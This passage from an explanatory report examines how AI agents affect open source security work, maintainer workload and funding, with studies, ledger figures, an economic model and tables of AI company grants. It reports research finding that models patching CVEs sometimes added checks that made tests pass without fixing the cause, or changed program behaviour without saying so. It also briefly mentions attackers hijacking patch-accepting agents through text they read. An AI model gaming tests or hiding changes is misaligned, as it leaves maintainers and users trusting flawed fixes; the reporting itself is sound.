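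AI-drafted patches are not always good. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated CVEs. In some runs the models had a single attempt, in others they could improve their patch with feedback from a checking tool, and in the rest they could explore freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, including how complete and correct the information was. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did.

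Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or added a check that made the tests pass without fixing the underlying cause. Sometimes they changed the program's behaviour without making the change obvious. These results are good evidence against releasing such patches unread, but weaker evidence about ordinary fixes, because the six flaws were unusually hard and some of the instructions were poor. The work began in May 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models.

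The results look better when skilled people are involved. Microsoft researchers used MDASH on the Linux kernel and sent 59 bug reports to its maintainers. By 11 November, these had led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). The researchers showed that eight of the flaws would give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

### Review

A plausible but wrong patch can be harder to deal with than no patch, because a maintainer has to understand it well enough to see the mistake. curl has had a steep rise in AI-assisted proposed changes. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, doesn't object to AI if the change is good, but he suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agents produced. Some paste in long AI-written explanations instead of answering in their own words. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals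 at a time, whether or not they use AI.

Maintainers bear almost all of this cost, since only they can accept a change. Companies have the same trouble with their own code. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) found that three in five teams ship code faster than it can be reviewed for security. The survey also found that AI coding tools speed up security development by 17%, while false positives from scanning tools add 30% to workloads. The two percentages have different bases, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

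Money cannot quickly produce more reviewers for a particular project. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, have announced that they will stop maintaining it in April 2027. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* writes that a skilled new team seems unlikely by the spring and that curl may have to drop its support for the library.

### Release

In October curl brought its release forward because someone had reported a high-severity flaw, a rating the project had given only twice since 2021. A week before the release, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project also planned to fix 21 less severe flaws. By release day the total had risen to 24. Stenberg then prepared new releases of three older versions, which took 55 separate patches. The team had paused work on new reports for a few days to get this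 done.

Copying a fix into an older version that people still use is called backporting. An agent can do much of the copying, but only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looked for flaws that projects had fixed in their main code but not in the version they distribute, and found thousands. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he explains that small teams often neglect the automation that would prevent this, or set it up and never use it. Agents have made a half-finished release process a more urgent risk, because these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find, including for attackers, who can locate the flaw from the public fix.

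### Installation

Agents have not removed the work of installing fixes, which falls to users. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that, in the Linux Foundation's survey of 308 people who work on security, 28% cited the risk of breaking something as a reason for postponing fixes and 22% cited a lack of time. Of those surveyed, 83% were worried about the extra maintenance from a high volume of updates, but only 44% felt prepared for it.

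Fear of breaking something is a familiar reason for companies to delay updates, so faster fixes upstream do not lead to equally fast protection downstream. Agents could help by testing an update against a company's own systems. At the moment they also add to the work, since 60% of respondents to a survey said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages in their code. ActiveState, which sells vetted packages, helped pay for the survey, and Abby Kearns, who runs the company, wrote the OpenSSF article about it.

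### How many findings end in a fix

Critics and defenders of Project Glasswing disagree about how much of its output has been useful. Poireault reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, of which 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Of the remaining 5,276, the ledger marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, but not the other 193. Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 11,813 candidates between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

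Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure, 629 flaws patched upstream. KIberblick says the 217 are only the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since published a fix, even if they never replied. The higher figure probably better reflects how many flaws are gone, although some maintainers may have acted on somebody else's report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that VulnCheck's article ended with an advertisement for its own product.

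The share of reported flaws that have been fixed has risen. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the dashboard's figures from May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. The other rows come from Anthropic's November figures, the two MDASH efforts, and KIberblick's own small scanning project.

| Source of the reports | Flaws reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
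|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| MDASH pilot, six projects, to 15 November 2026 | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| MDASH, Linux kernel, to 11 November 2026 | 59 | 38 | 64% |
| KIberblick, 15 projects, November 2026 | 120 | about 96 | 80% |

The smaller efforts checked every finding first, and KIberblick credits its own high rate to this. Checking probably explains part of the difference. But the pilot's six projects had already received security funding and taken part in a programme with GitHub, while Anthropic's reports went to 680 projects of all kinds, some of which may have nobody to answer them. All these figures come from organisations with something to promote.

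An unfixed flaw may also matter very little. By November VulnCheck had found 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. That low number is a reason to let some fixes wait, though it may partly reflect projects fixing flaws before attackers had much chance to use them. Maintainers still have to read a report to know whether the fix can wait.

### What happens to the public-good problem

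In the earlier example of a public good, a fix cost $20,000 and each of 1,000 firms would gain $500 from it, so no firm would pay for it alone. Suppose that finding the flaw accounted for $12,000 of the cost, and triage, repair, review and release for the other $8,000. If an agent reduces the cost of finding to $50, the position of firm *i* becomes:

cost of finding ($50) < *b*ᵢ ($500) < cost of everything else ($8,000)

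Each firm would now gain $450 by searching if someone else paid the $8,000 for the rest of the work, but no firm would gain by paying that itself. Searching used to be too expensive for a single user and is now cheap enough for all of them, but nobody pays for the rest, which is still a public good.

Searching has private rewards, even though a firm could save its $50 by waiting for another to search. A bank learns early about a danger to its own systems, a researcher gets credit for a CVE, and an AI company shows what its model can do. If 40 of them search at once and report the same flaw, they spend $2,000 on searches when $50 would have been enough. If the maintainer needs half an hour to recognise each of the 39 duplicates, they take another 19.5 hours of work without making the library safer. The senders don't pay for those hours, so they have no reason to take them into account.

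Torvalds's complaint about the kernel list describes this. Anthropic's ledger probably shows it too, since the duplicates there rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, by VulnCheck's count. Garrity's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else will find and fix the flaw first. In an earlier post, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Some of the other duplicates may come from Anthropic's own models finding the same flaw twice.

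Free-riding would stop mattering for this fix if agents brought the cost of the whole job below $500. But a firm can't buy the whole job from an agent, because only a maintainer can accept and release the patch. If 40 firms each send a finished patch with tests, the maintainer has 40 patches to compare. A firm that doesn't want to wait can repair its own copy, but that protects nobody else.

### Whether agents can do the reviewing as well

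People who expect agents to take over review can point to how quickly the earlier steps changed. In 2025 maintainers complained about worthless AI reports, and by mid-2026 many complained about getting too many good ones. Automated checks are also getting cheaper. If their price fell to a tenth within a year, a check that costs $10 today would cost $1, and a project could afford to have several models examine every patch.

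Sceptics answer that a reviewer needs to know things that are not in the code. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that agents can help with repairs at scale only if skilled engineers who know the codebase supervise them, and that highly automated pipelines are currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws. Curl's rejection of 19 Anthropic reports points to a similar difficulty, since what counts as a vulnerability depends partly on how people are supposed to use the software. Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend that projects document this intended use and the configurations they do not support. That would help both agents and human reporters, but a maintainer has to find time to write it.

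Cheaper AI won't necessarily reduce maintainers' workload, because it also makes searching for flaws cheaper and so brings in more reports. The workload depends on how long a person still has to spend on each one. If OpenSSL's maintainers need half an hour per report, they can handle only 36 a month within the old 18 hours, even if the agent is free. If they need five minutes, they can handle 216. To get from 30 minutes to five, they would have to trust the agent's verdict on most reports without repeating its work.

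That trust will probably come sooner for some tasks than for others. An agent that claims to have reproduced a crash can supply a test that a maintainer can run with little effort. A claim that a patch is correct is much harder to check, as the 1Password experiments showed, and a mistake reaches every user who installs the release. Attackers would also have reason to hijack an agent that can accept changes, and they could try to do so through the text it has to read from strangers. For the next few years at least, projects will probably let agents sort incoming reports and draft patches, but still need a person, paid or unpaid, to approve what the project publishes.

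## How projects earn money and how AI agents reduce that income

As long as a person has to approve each release, open source projects need either income or volunteers. Employers pay some maintainers. Others rely on donations, support contracts, consulting or products they sell alongside the free code. Several of these sources depend on users visiting the project's website or contacting its maintainers. Users do this less often when an AI agent chooses the package and writes the code that uses it.

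### Donations

More maintainers in Tidelift's survey named donations than any other source of income, but the amounts seem to be small. GitHub Sponsors, the most widely used platform, has let users make monthly or one-time payments to developers since 2019. GitHub doesn't release bulk data on these payments, so Hiltz and Ghaleb (2026), in *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships*, wrote a program that records who sponsors whom from user profiles. In 72 hours, it found 40,549 accounts that gave money, 7,343 that received it and another 1,256 that did both. By March 2026 it had recorded 63,549 sponsorships, or about seven per recipient.

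Individual sponsors' payments are private, so Hiltz and Ghaleb estimate a developer's minimum income by multiplying the number of sponsors by the cheapest monthly option. For example, a developer with seven sponsors and a $5 option earns at least $35 a month. The real figure could be much higher, because some sponsors choose more expensive options and one-time gifts soon disappear from public profiles. Still, a developer would need 1,000 sponsors paying $5 a month to earn $60,000 a year.

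Many projects never ask for money. Tsakpinis and Pretschner (2025), in *Analyzing the Usage of Donation Platforms for PyPI Libraries*, examined 586,866 PyPI packages and found that 6.0% linked to a donation platform. The share was 14.3% among the most important tenth, ranked by how other packages depend on them, and 24.2% among the top 1%. In the top tenth, about two-thirds of the packages with links belonged to organisations, although individuals presumably need the money more. Only 3.1% of links appeared on PyPI, and more than a quarter of the GitHub Sponsors links there were out of date.

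Donation links were more common among packages that other packages use. Between 56% and 73% of direct dependencies had one, probably because the same few popular packages appear in thousands of dependency lists. However, a project with a link may not have received any donations.

The Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry launched with several partners, asks companies for larger sums. Members voluntarily promise to pay maintainers at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ and to publish what they paid, according to The PHP Foundation. A company with 500 developers would owe at least $1 million a year, nearly as much as GitHub's fund of November 2024. Frontend Masters' *Supporting Open Source in 2026* puts the training company's own giving at $50,000, the pledge's annual minimum for an employer with 25 developers.

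### Support, consulting and paid products

Support contracts pay for most of OpenSSL's work. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) points out that smaller projects often find customers for support and consulting through their documentation and public discussions. A firm with a problem reads the manual or asks a question and comes across the people who wrote the code.

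Other projects sell a product alongside their free code. Adam Wathan created Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for designing web pages, and his company, Tailwind Labs, sold ready-made templates and page components. A developer with a question would search Google, land on the documentation, see the paid products and perhaps buy one (The Decoder, *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning for every business*). Coding assistants now answer such questions in the developer's code editor.

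In January 2026 Wathan laid off three of the company's four engineers. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Wathan said that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though Tailwind was more popular than ever. The company had about six months of money left. Wathan also turned down a volunteer's proposal to publish a version of the documentation that language models can read more easily, because that version did not mention the paid products.

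AI may not explain the whole loss. In *Tailwind UI is now Tailwind Plus*, Wathan described Tailwind's main product as "a one-time purchase with lifetime access". Joost argues in *Tailwind paradox* that this pricing would have failed even without AI, because the company collected all of a customer's money upfront, owed updates forever, and would eventually run out of developers willing to pay $299.

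The figures are consistent with that explanation. If revenue had fallen in proportion to traffic, it would have dropped by 40%. It fell by 80%, so each visit brought in only a third of what it used to, assuming both declines cover the same period. Perhaps most of the likely buyers already had a licence, or agents could now write similar page components for almost nothing.

Five companies, including Vercel and Google AI Studio, promised within two days to sponsor Tailwind CSS, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. Sponsorship also depends partly on attention. Tailwind Labs tells sponsors on its *Partners* page that their brand will appear in front of tens of millions of developers.

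In September the team joined Shopify, which provides software for online shops and uses Tailwind. Nichols (2026) describes the deal as an acquisition in *Tailwind finds “stable, long-term home” with Shopify acquisition*. According to Wathan (2026), in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, the framework remains free and gets more than 110 million installs a week, but the team no longer sells its products to new customers. Tailwind still has paid maintainers, but a single large user, Shopify, now pays them.

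### A model of the lost income

Koren and colleagues built an economic model of widespread vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and an AI agent builds it, often from open source packages the person never looks at. The model has two groups, developers who write packages and users who need them.

A developer pays to build a package before knowing how good it will be. Most packages turn out mediocre and a few excellent. The developer then publishes the package only if

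*r* × *n* ≥ *c*

where *r* is what the developer gains from each user, *n* is the number of users, and *c* is the fixed cost of packaging, documenting and maintaining the package. The gain *r* includes reputation and job offers as well as money. Better packages attract more users, so developers publish only those above a certain quality.

Each user picks the package that suits them best, then decides whether to use it directly or through an agent. The share who choose the agent is

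*v* = *a*³ / (1 + *a*³)

where *a* is how productive a package is through an agent compared with direct use. If the two are equal, half of the users choose the agent. If the agent is a third better, 70% do. The exponent expresses how readily people switch between the two. Koren and colleagues use values of 3 and 4, based on field experiments with AI coding assistants.

Having the agent as an option makes each package more useful to the average user, by a factor of

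*u* = 1 / ∛(1 − *v*)

which is 1.49 when *v* is 70%. Developers benefit too, because they build new packages out of existing ones. This lowers their development costs by about 12%.

Maintainers, however, lose income. The model assumes that they gain only from direct users, who read the documentation, report bugs and notice paid products:

*r* = *r*₀ × (1 − *v*)

Here *r*₀ is the gain per user before agents. When 70% of users choose an agent, *r* falls by 70%, and a maintainer needs more than three times as many users to cover the same cost *c*. The total number of users in the model is fixed, so only 30% as many packages can have enough users.

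Users' total benefit *U* compared with the time before agents is

*U* = *q* × *u* × ∛(*N*²)

where *q* is the average quality of published packages and *N* is the number of them, both relative to their earlier levels. A larger *N* helps because a user is more likely to find a package that fits. With 70% of users choosing agents, the formula gives:

0.95 × 1.49 × 0.45 = 0.64

Users end up 36% worse off, even though each package has become 49% more useful to them. Each user gains by switching to an agent and has no reason to consider the income projects lose, since one person's choice hardly affects which packages exist.

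Koren and colleagues also consider a short run in which only developers use agents and everyone else still uses packages directly. With their preferred values and the same 70% share, their formulas give the following results, where 100 is the level before agents:

| | Only developers use agents | Users switch as well |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 116 | 26 |
| Packages published | 100 | 30 |
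| Average quality | 105 | 95 |
| Users' total benefit | 105 | 64 |

In the short run, cheaper development attracts more developers while income per user stays the same. Once users switch to AI agents, the lost income far outweighs the savings. The decline also reinforces itself, because developers have higher costs when there are fewer good packages to build on.

### Which assumptions drive the result

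The most important assumption is that all income comes from direct use. OpenSSL's support customers have contracts whether or not their programmers read the manual, and employers pay some maintainers for their work. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' time. Such income would soften the decline, though an employer might also fund less maintenance if the project became less visible.

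The result also requires users to switch between direct use and an agent more readily than they switch between packages. Koren and colleagues found no estimate of how readily open source users switch between packages, so they borrowed one from research on video games. If both kinds of switching were equally easy, the formulas imply that users would be exactly as well off as before, even if maintainers gained no new income.

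The model treats packages as alike except for their quality. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some are infrastructure, which many programs depend on but few people notice. Such packages have less income for agents to reduce. Hardly anyone visited a website about XZ before the backdoor, so agents could not have much reduced the income of its maintainer, Lasse Collin. The model fits a project like Tailwind better than it fits the small, old libraries that have caused some of the worst security scares.

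The model assumes that agents make new packages cheaper to build but don't change the cost *c* of publishing and maintaining them. People who expect agents to help maintainers would dispute that assumption. By the model's formulas, a 70% cut in *c* would fully offset the effect of a 70% loss of income per user on the number of published packages. Average quality would still fall by a third, because weaker packages would become worth publishing.

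So far, a saving of that size looks unlikely. Agents can draft patches, but they have also multiplied the reports that maintainers must read. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI's large gains in writing code shrink before release because people remain the bottleneck. Four large app marketplaces had a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

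### What has happened so far

There is good evidence that people ask each other fewer questions. Koren and colleagues cite a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Activity there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar sites whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Questions about Tailwind also declined there while downloads of Tailwind rose. *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party* quotes an article about later experiments by Koren's group with six coding models. According to the article, packages that the models often recommended gained many downloads without a matching rise in engagement.

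The predicted fall in the number of packages has not appeared. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) tracked new packages on four registries. Their growth slowed between December 2022 and January 2025, after ChatGPT's release, but measures of public creation have risen since coding agents came into use. The model does not predict this rise even in the short run, when it expects the number of published packages to stay level. The data do not show whether agents caused the increase or how many of the new packages are good. Maintainers may also take years to give up on a project that no longer pays.

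A more careful comparison is possible with GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI coding assistant, because it fully supported the language Python but not R. *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) followed 1,351 packages that exist in both languages before and after access to Copilot widened in October 2021. Downloads of the Python versions rose by 10.3% relative to the R versions. Forks, the copies developers make to work on the code themselves, rose by 2.6%. Forking is a form of engagement, so this increase counts against the model.

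Batikas also found that developers' choice of dependencies narrowed, as if about 28 of 961 packages had disappeared. Only the quarter of packages that already had the most dependents gained extra ones. When Batikas asked similar models to complete real code, they suggested packages from that top quarter 2.33 times as often. At the time, Copilot only completed code, and a person still chose the packages. An agent that chooses packages itself could narrow the selection further.

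On balance, the evidence supports the claim that engagement with a project can fall even when its use does not, but it does not yet support the claim that open source will shrink as a result. Tailwind shows how much one company can lose, but its pricing makes it a poor guide to a typical project's losses.

### What AI platforms would have to pay

Koren and colleagues calculate how much income maintainers would need if 70% of use went through agents. If income per user fell by more than 11%, developers would start fewer projects than they did before agents. If a direct user brings in $1 on average, a user who works through an agent would therefore have to bring in at least 84 cents. If agent users paid nothing, at least 84% of the original income would have to come from sources that do not depend on how people use the software, such as grants or company licences.

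That target is stricter than users need. By the same formulas, users would be as well off as before if each agent user brought in about 35 cents, because agents also make the packages more useful. But income per user and the number of published packages would then be 45% lower than before. The model doesn't include security flaws, so it can't show whether the remaining maintainers would keep their packages safe.

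Koren and colleagues propose raising the money through a "Spotify for open source", in which AI platforms would share part of their subscription income with maintainers according to how often agents use each package. Koren and colleagues assume that audited records of which packages an agent loads would be cheap to collect, because the platforms already meter their customers' use closely.

Use would be hard to count fairly because downloads don't show how many people use a package. Downloads of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, rose by 93% in a year to more than 2 billion, according to Probabl's *Data deep dive #1*. Amplifying's *npm downloads* describes a week in May 2026 when daily installs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then immediately fell back. One automated system can install the same package thousands of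 times. A platform could avoid counting these repeat installs by counting each subscriber once per package.

A platform that paid open source projects would still have to decide which packages to pay. If it paid only those that the agent chose, a hidden dependency like XZ would get nothing. If it paid every component equally, each would get very little. Suppose a platform set aside $1 a month per subscriber, and each subscriber's agent used 1,180 components, the average that Black Duck found in commercial applications. A package used by a million subscribers would receive about $850 a month. That would help someone who maintains sudo in their spare time, but it would not pay for a second maintainer.

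Payment by use also invites cheating. If all subscriptions went into one pool, a maintainer could run agents constantly to load a package and collect other subscribers' money. The platform could prevent most of this by dividing each subscriber's money only among the packages that subscriber used, because a fake subscription would then cost more than it earned. A maintainer could still split one library into ten to collect ten shares. The platform would also have a reason to avoid payments, and could, for instance, have its agents copy a small function instead of loading the package that contains it.

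Even if the counts were accurate, paying by them would send money to the packages that models already choose most often, which may not be the ones that most need repair. A small compression library can go years without new features and then need weeks of urgent security work.

It is also unclear who would collect the money. Open source licences give maintainers no right to demand a share, and a platform that paid voluntarily would have higher costs than rivals that didn't. Koren and colleagues accept that the scheme needs coordination among AI providers. Even then, it would raise nothing from people who run freely available models on their own computers, because they pay no subscription.

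Many maintainers would also be hard to pay, since three-quarters of the most important 1% of PyPI packages have no donation link. A foundation could hold the money and distribute it based on security needs as well as use. That would remove much of the counting of use and some of the cheating, but it would make the scheme similar to an ordinary grant programme funded by AI companies.

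## What AI companies give in money, models and staff

AI companies already fund grant programmes for open source security, but they mostly give in-kind support (model access, computing credits or staff time). Cash is worth counting separately because only cash can pay a maintainer to review a patch.

### The $12.5 million grant round

On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. AWS said its share was $2.5 million. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* counts five corporate donors, treating GitHub as part of Microsoft. An equal split among five would also be $2.5 million each.

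Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* sets a goal of helping at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools. Split evenly, the funding would come to $1,250 per project, which pays for less than two days of an engineer's time. Presumably, most projects will get tools and advice, and a few will get staff.

A grant to FreeBSD, a free operating system, gives an estimate of staff costs. FOSS Force's *FreeBSD Launches AI-Assisted Project to Find and Fix Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Alpha-Omega gave $250,000 to put at least three members of FreeBSD's security team on contract for six months, with free access to AI models. If three people work full-time, the grant covers 1.5 person-years at about $167,000 each. The cost per person-year is higher if they work part-time.

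At $167,000 each, the $12.5 million would buy 75 person-years. But only about half of the more than $7 million Alpha-Omega paid out in 2025 went to security engineers at large foundations, while $1.75 million went to package registries and $1.25 million to audits. If half of the new money also goes to engineers, it will buy about 37 person-years. That would be six weeks for each of the 311 apparently single-maintainer packages that Tsakpinis and colleagues found near the top of PyPI, with nothing left for packages in other languages.

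Some of the money has gone to the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language. It hired Jacob Finkelman, who has worked on Rust's package manager since 2018, full-time for six months. The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* describes the job as finding flaws in Rust and its most important packages, and separating real reports from false ones before they reach a maintainer. The PHP Foundation received a similar grant for a six-month post held by Volker Dusch, who must also plan how to sustain the work afterwards.

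Drupal, a system for building websites, divided its grant among several people. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* that an engineer there cannot approve their own fix, so one full-time engineer would probably have produced work faster than volunteers could review it. The grant pays one person to write fixes, two members of the volunteer security team to review them, and another to secure Drupal's distribution system. The team had promised to resolve eight security issues in six months and resolved ten in six weeks. By the end of October, Alpha-Omega put the total at 256 advisories in five months. That total is a poor measure of how much safer Drupal has become, but volunteers would have struggled to handle so many advisories.

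Alpha-Omega also supported an audit of Mbed TLS, completed in October, six months before the library's maintainers are due to leave. Unless a new team takes over, nobody will deal with flaws found after that.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. It promised participants up to $100 million in credits for the model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). They can scan their own software as well as open source code, so the share that benefits open source may be much smaller.

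The cash part was $4 million. The Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million, equal to more than half of its 2024 income. The other $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation. That matches each donor's share of the grant round announced three weeks earlier if the donors split it equally, so it may be the same money announced twice.

By June, the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations and said the company would shift its support towards verifying and patching flaws, which had become the new bottleneck. In August Anthropic announced the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for organisations that help maintainers fix flaws, automate scanning and patching, or try more ambitious defences. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude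 Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) specifies that the whole sum is in credits, so the fund still doesn't pay anyone's wages. Anthropic does pay for some human work elsewhere, through the six security firms that check its models' findings.

In January Anthropic agreed to give the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years. The money is mainly for security but also supports the foundation's core work, according to Willison's *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* (2026).

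### Patch the Planet

OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June 2026 with three security companies, Trail of Bits, HackerOne and Calif. The project mainly contributes skilled staff. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives no budget but describes engineers who ask maintainers what help they want, then check every finding by hand and write patches and tests. Maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose flaws. They also receive ChatGPT Pro subscriptions and credits for automated use of OpenAI's models, and some get Codex Security, a tool for finding flaws.

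In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go language. They proposed 64 changes, and maintainers had already accepted 37 of them, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Besides security fixes, the changes included tests, automatic scanning and features that maintainers had never got round to adding. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote and accepted eight fixes of their own within hours of a private report.

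Trail of Bits had assigned dozens of engineers. If that means 24, the week took a little under half a person-year, which would cost about $77,000 at FreeBSD's rate, though consultants usually charge more. Trail of Bits estimates that OpenAI's model took less than a day to build one set of automated tests that would have taken an expert two to three weeks, but says the expensive part is now confirming findings and writing patches that maintainers will accept. Patch the Planet pays for more of that work than a gift of credits would. However, the numbers come from the companies that run the programme and cover its most heavily staffed week.

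### Free subscriptions for maintainers

In February 2026 Anthropic offered maintainers of large projects six free months of its $200-a-month Claude Max plan. The offer was open to up to 10,000 people, according to *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026). If all the places were filled, the subscriptions would be worth $12 million at list price, nearly as much as the March grant round. A week later OpenAI offered six months of ChatGPT Pro, which had the same price. OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* adds credits from a $1 million fund for projects that use AI to review changes or prepare releases.

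GitHub's offer reaches more people. More than 280,000 maintainers are eligible for its assistant Copilot Pro and other services, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, which doesn't give an end date for the offer.

A subscription can save maintainers hours of work, and some would otherwise pay for one themselves. But maintainers who don't have time to use it gain very little, however high its list price.

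### GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund

GitHub's fund pays $6,000 of each $10,000 grant during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two security checks, six and twelve months later. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes the fourth session, in which the fund spent more than $500,000 on 50 projects. At FreeBSD's rate, each grant pays for about three weeks of work. Much of the money comes from companies outside the AI industry that use open source, such as American Express, Shopify and Stripe.

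In March GitHub announced another $5.5 million for the fund in "Azure credits and funding". It also promised each project in the fourth session $100,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Fifty projects at $100,000 in credits and $10,000 in cash each come to exactly $5.5 million, so the total is probably about $5 million in credits and $500,000 in cash.

By GitHub's count, the first 138 projects had published 191 new CVEs and found more than 600 leaked passwords or keys. Finding a leaked key clearly helps if the project then replaces it. The CVEs show that maintainers were looking for flaws and disclosing them, but some might have done so without the fund.

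### Why credits cannot pay a reviewer

| Programme | Cash | In-kind support at list price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 grant round | $12.5M | None announced | Six months for the Rust, PHP and Drupal grants |
| Project Glasswing | $4M, of which $2.5M may be part of the March round | Up to $100M in credits | Not fixed |
| Defender Advantage Fund | None | $35M in credits | Not announced |
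| Anthropic's Python grant | $1.5M | None announced | Two years |
| Patch the Planet | Not disclosed | Engineers' time, subscriptions and credits | Not announced |
| Anthropic's first free subscriptions | None | Up to $12M | Six months |
| OpenAI's free subscriptions | None | $1M in credits, plus subscriptions | Six months |
| GitHub's fund, fourth session | $0.5M | About $5M in credits | One year |

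The cash comes to between $16 million and $18.5 million, depending on whether Anthropic's $2.5 million counts once or twice. That would pay for roughly 96 to 111 person-years of work if all of it were spent on staff. The in-kind support with a known value comes to as much as $153 million, or eight to ten times the cash.

The two amounts aren't comparable. List price is what a customer would pay for the credits, but giving them away may cost the AI company much less, and they may be worth much less to a maintainer who would never have bought so many. The recipient also can't sell the credits to hire someone. OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source Program Terms* state that benefits have "no cash value" and forbid recipients to sell, exchange or share them.

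Credits also run into the limit on reviewers' time. Suppose that a project has credits worth *K*, that an agent spends *p* on each draft patch, and that reviewers have *H* hours and need *h* hours per patch. The number of patches the project can release is the smaller of two figures:

min(*K* / *p*, *H* / *h*)

With $100,000 in credits and a cost of $50 per draft, an agent could write 2,000 patches. If reviewers have 100 hours and each patch takes them an hour, the project can release only 100. Those 100 drafts use $5,000 in credits, and the other $95,000 doesn't increase the number of patches released. Reviewing the remaining 1,900 drafts would take 1,900 hours and cost roughly $175,000 in cash, at FreeBSD's rate and 1,800 working hours a year.

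Credits can still help the reviewers if an agent reduces *h*, for instance by supplying a test that demonstrates the flaw. Credits can also free up cash that a project would have spent on AI. FreeBSD can spend its whole grant on people because the models are free. According to Kamdem, its team uses the models only to find and analyse flaws, and writes every patch by hand.

### Whether AI companies owe more

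One argument for making AI companies pay is that their products create extra work for maintainers. In *Patch the Planet*, Sherrets and Singh, who work for OpenAI's partner HackerOne, write that automated tools have made it less work to file a report than to confirm one. The sender saves time while the maintainer has to do the checking, much as a factory's neighbours have to live with its smoke. When the Linux Foundation announced the March grants, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, similarly described a problem that "AI tools are causing" and said that grants alone would not solve it.

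At FreeBSD's rate, Robinson's two to eight hours of triage per report would cost about $185 to $740. Triaging the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November would therefore cost roughly $0.9 million to $3.8 million. Anthropic's cash gifts of $5.5 million exceed that, but they went to a few foundations, while the reports went to 680 projects. The estimate also leaves out the cost of repairs and of triaging reports from people who use Anthropic's models, who probably send more reports than the company does.

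A second argument for charging AI companies is that they built their products on open source. Much of language models' programming ability comes from training on public code, and the programs they write still depend on open source packages. It is harder to calculate a payment from this argument than from the first. It also supports charging banks and cloud providers, which have built profitable businesses on open source under licences that require no payment.

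AI companies can reply that attackers would find the same flaws anyway. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. If that is right, an AI company that stopped searching would only give attackers a better chance of finding the flaws first.

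That is a good reason to search for flaws, but it doesn't settle who should pay for triage. The duplicate and false reports that maintainers have to handle come entirely from people trying to help or get credit. Attackers also wouldn't have found every flaw that an AI company reports, and many of those flaws are too minor to be worth an attacker's time.

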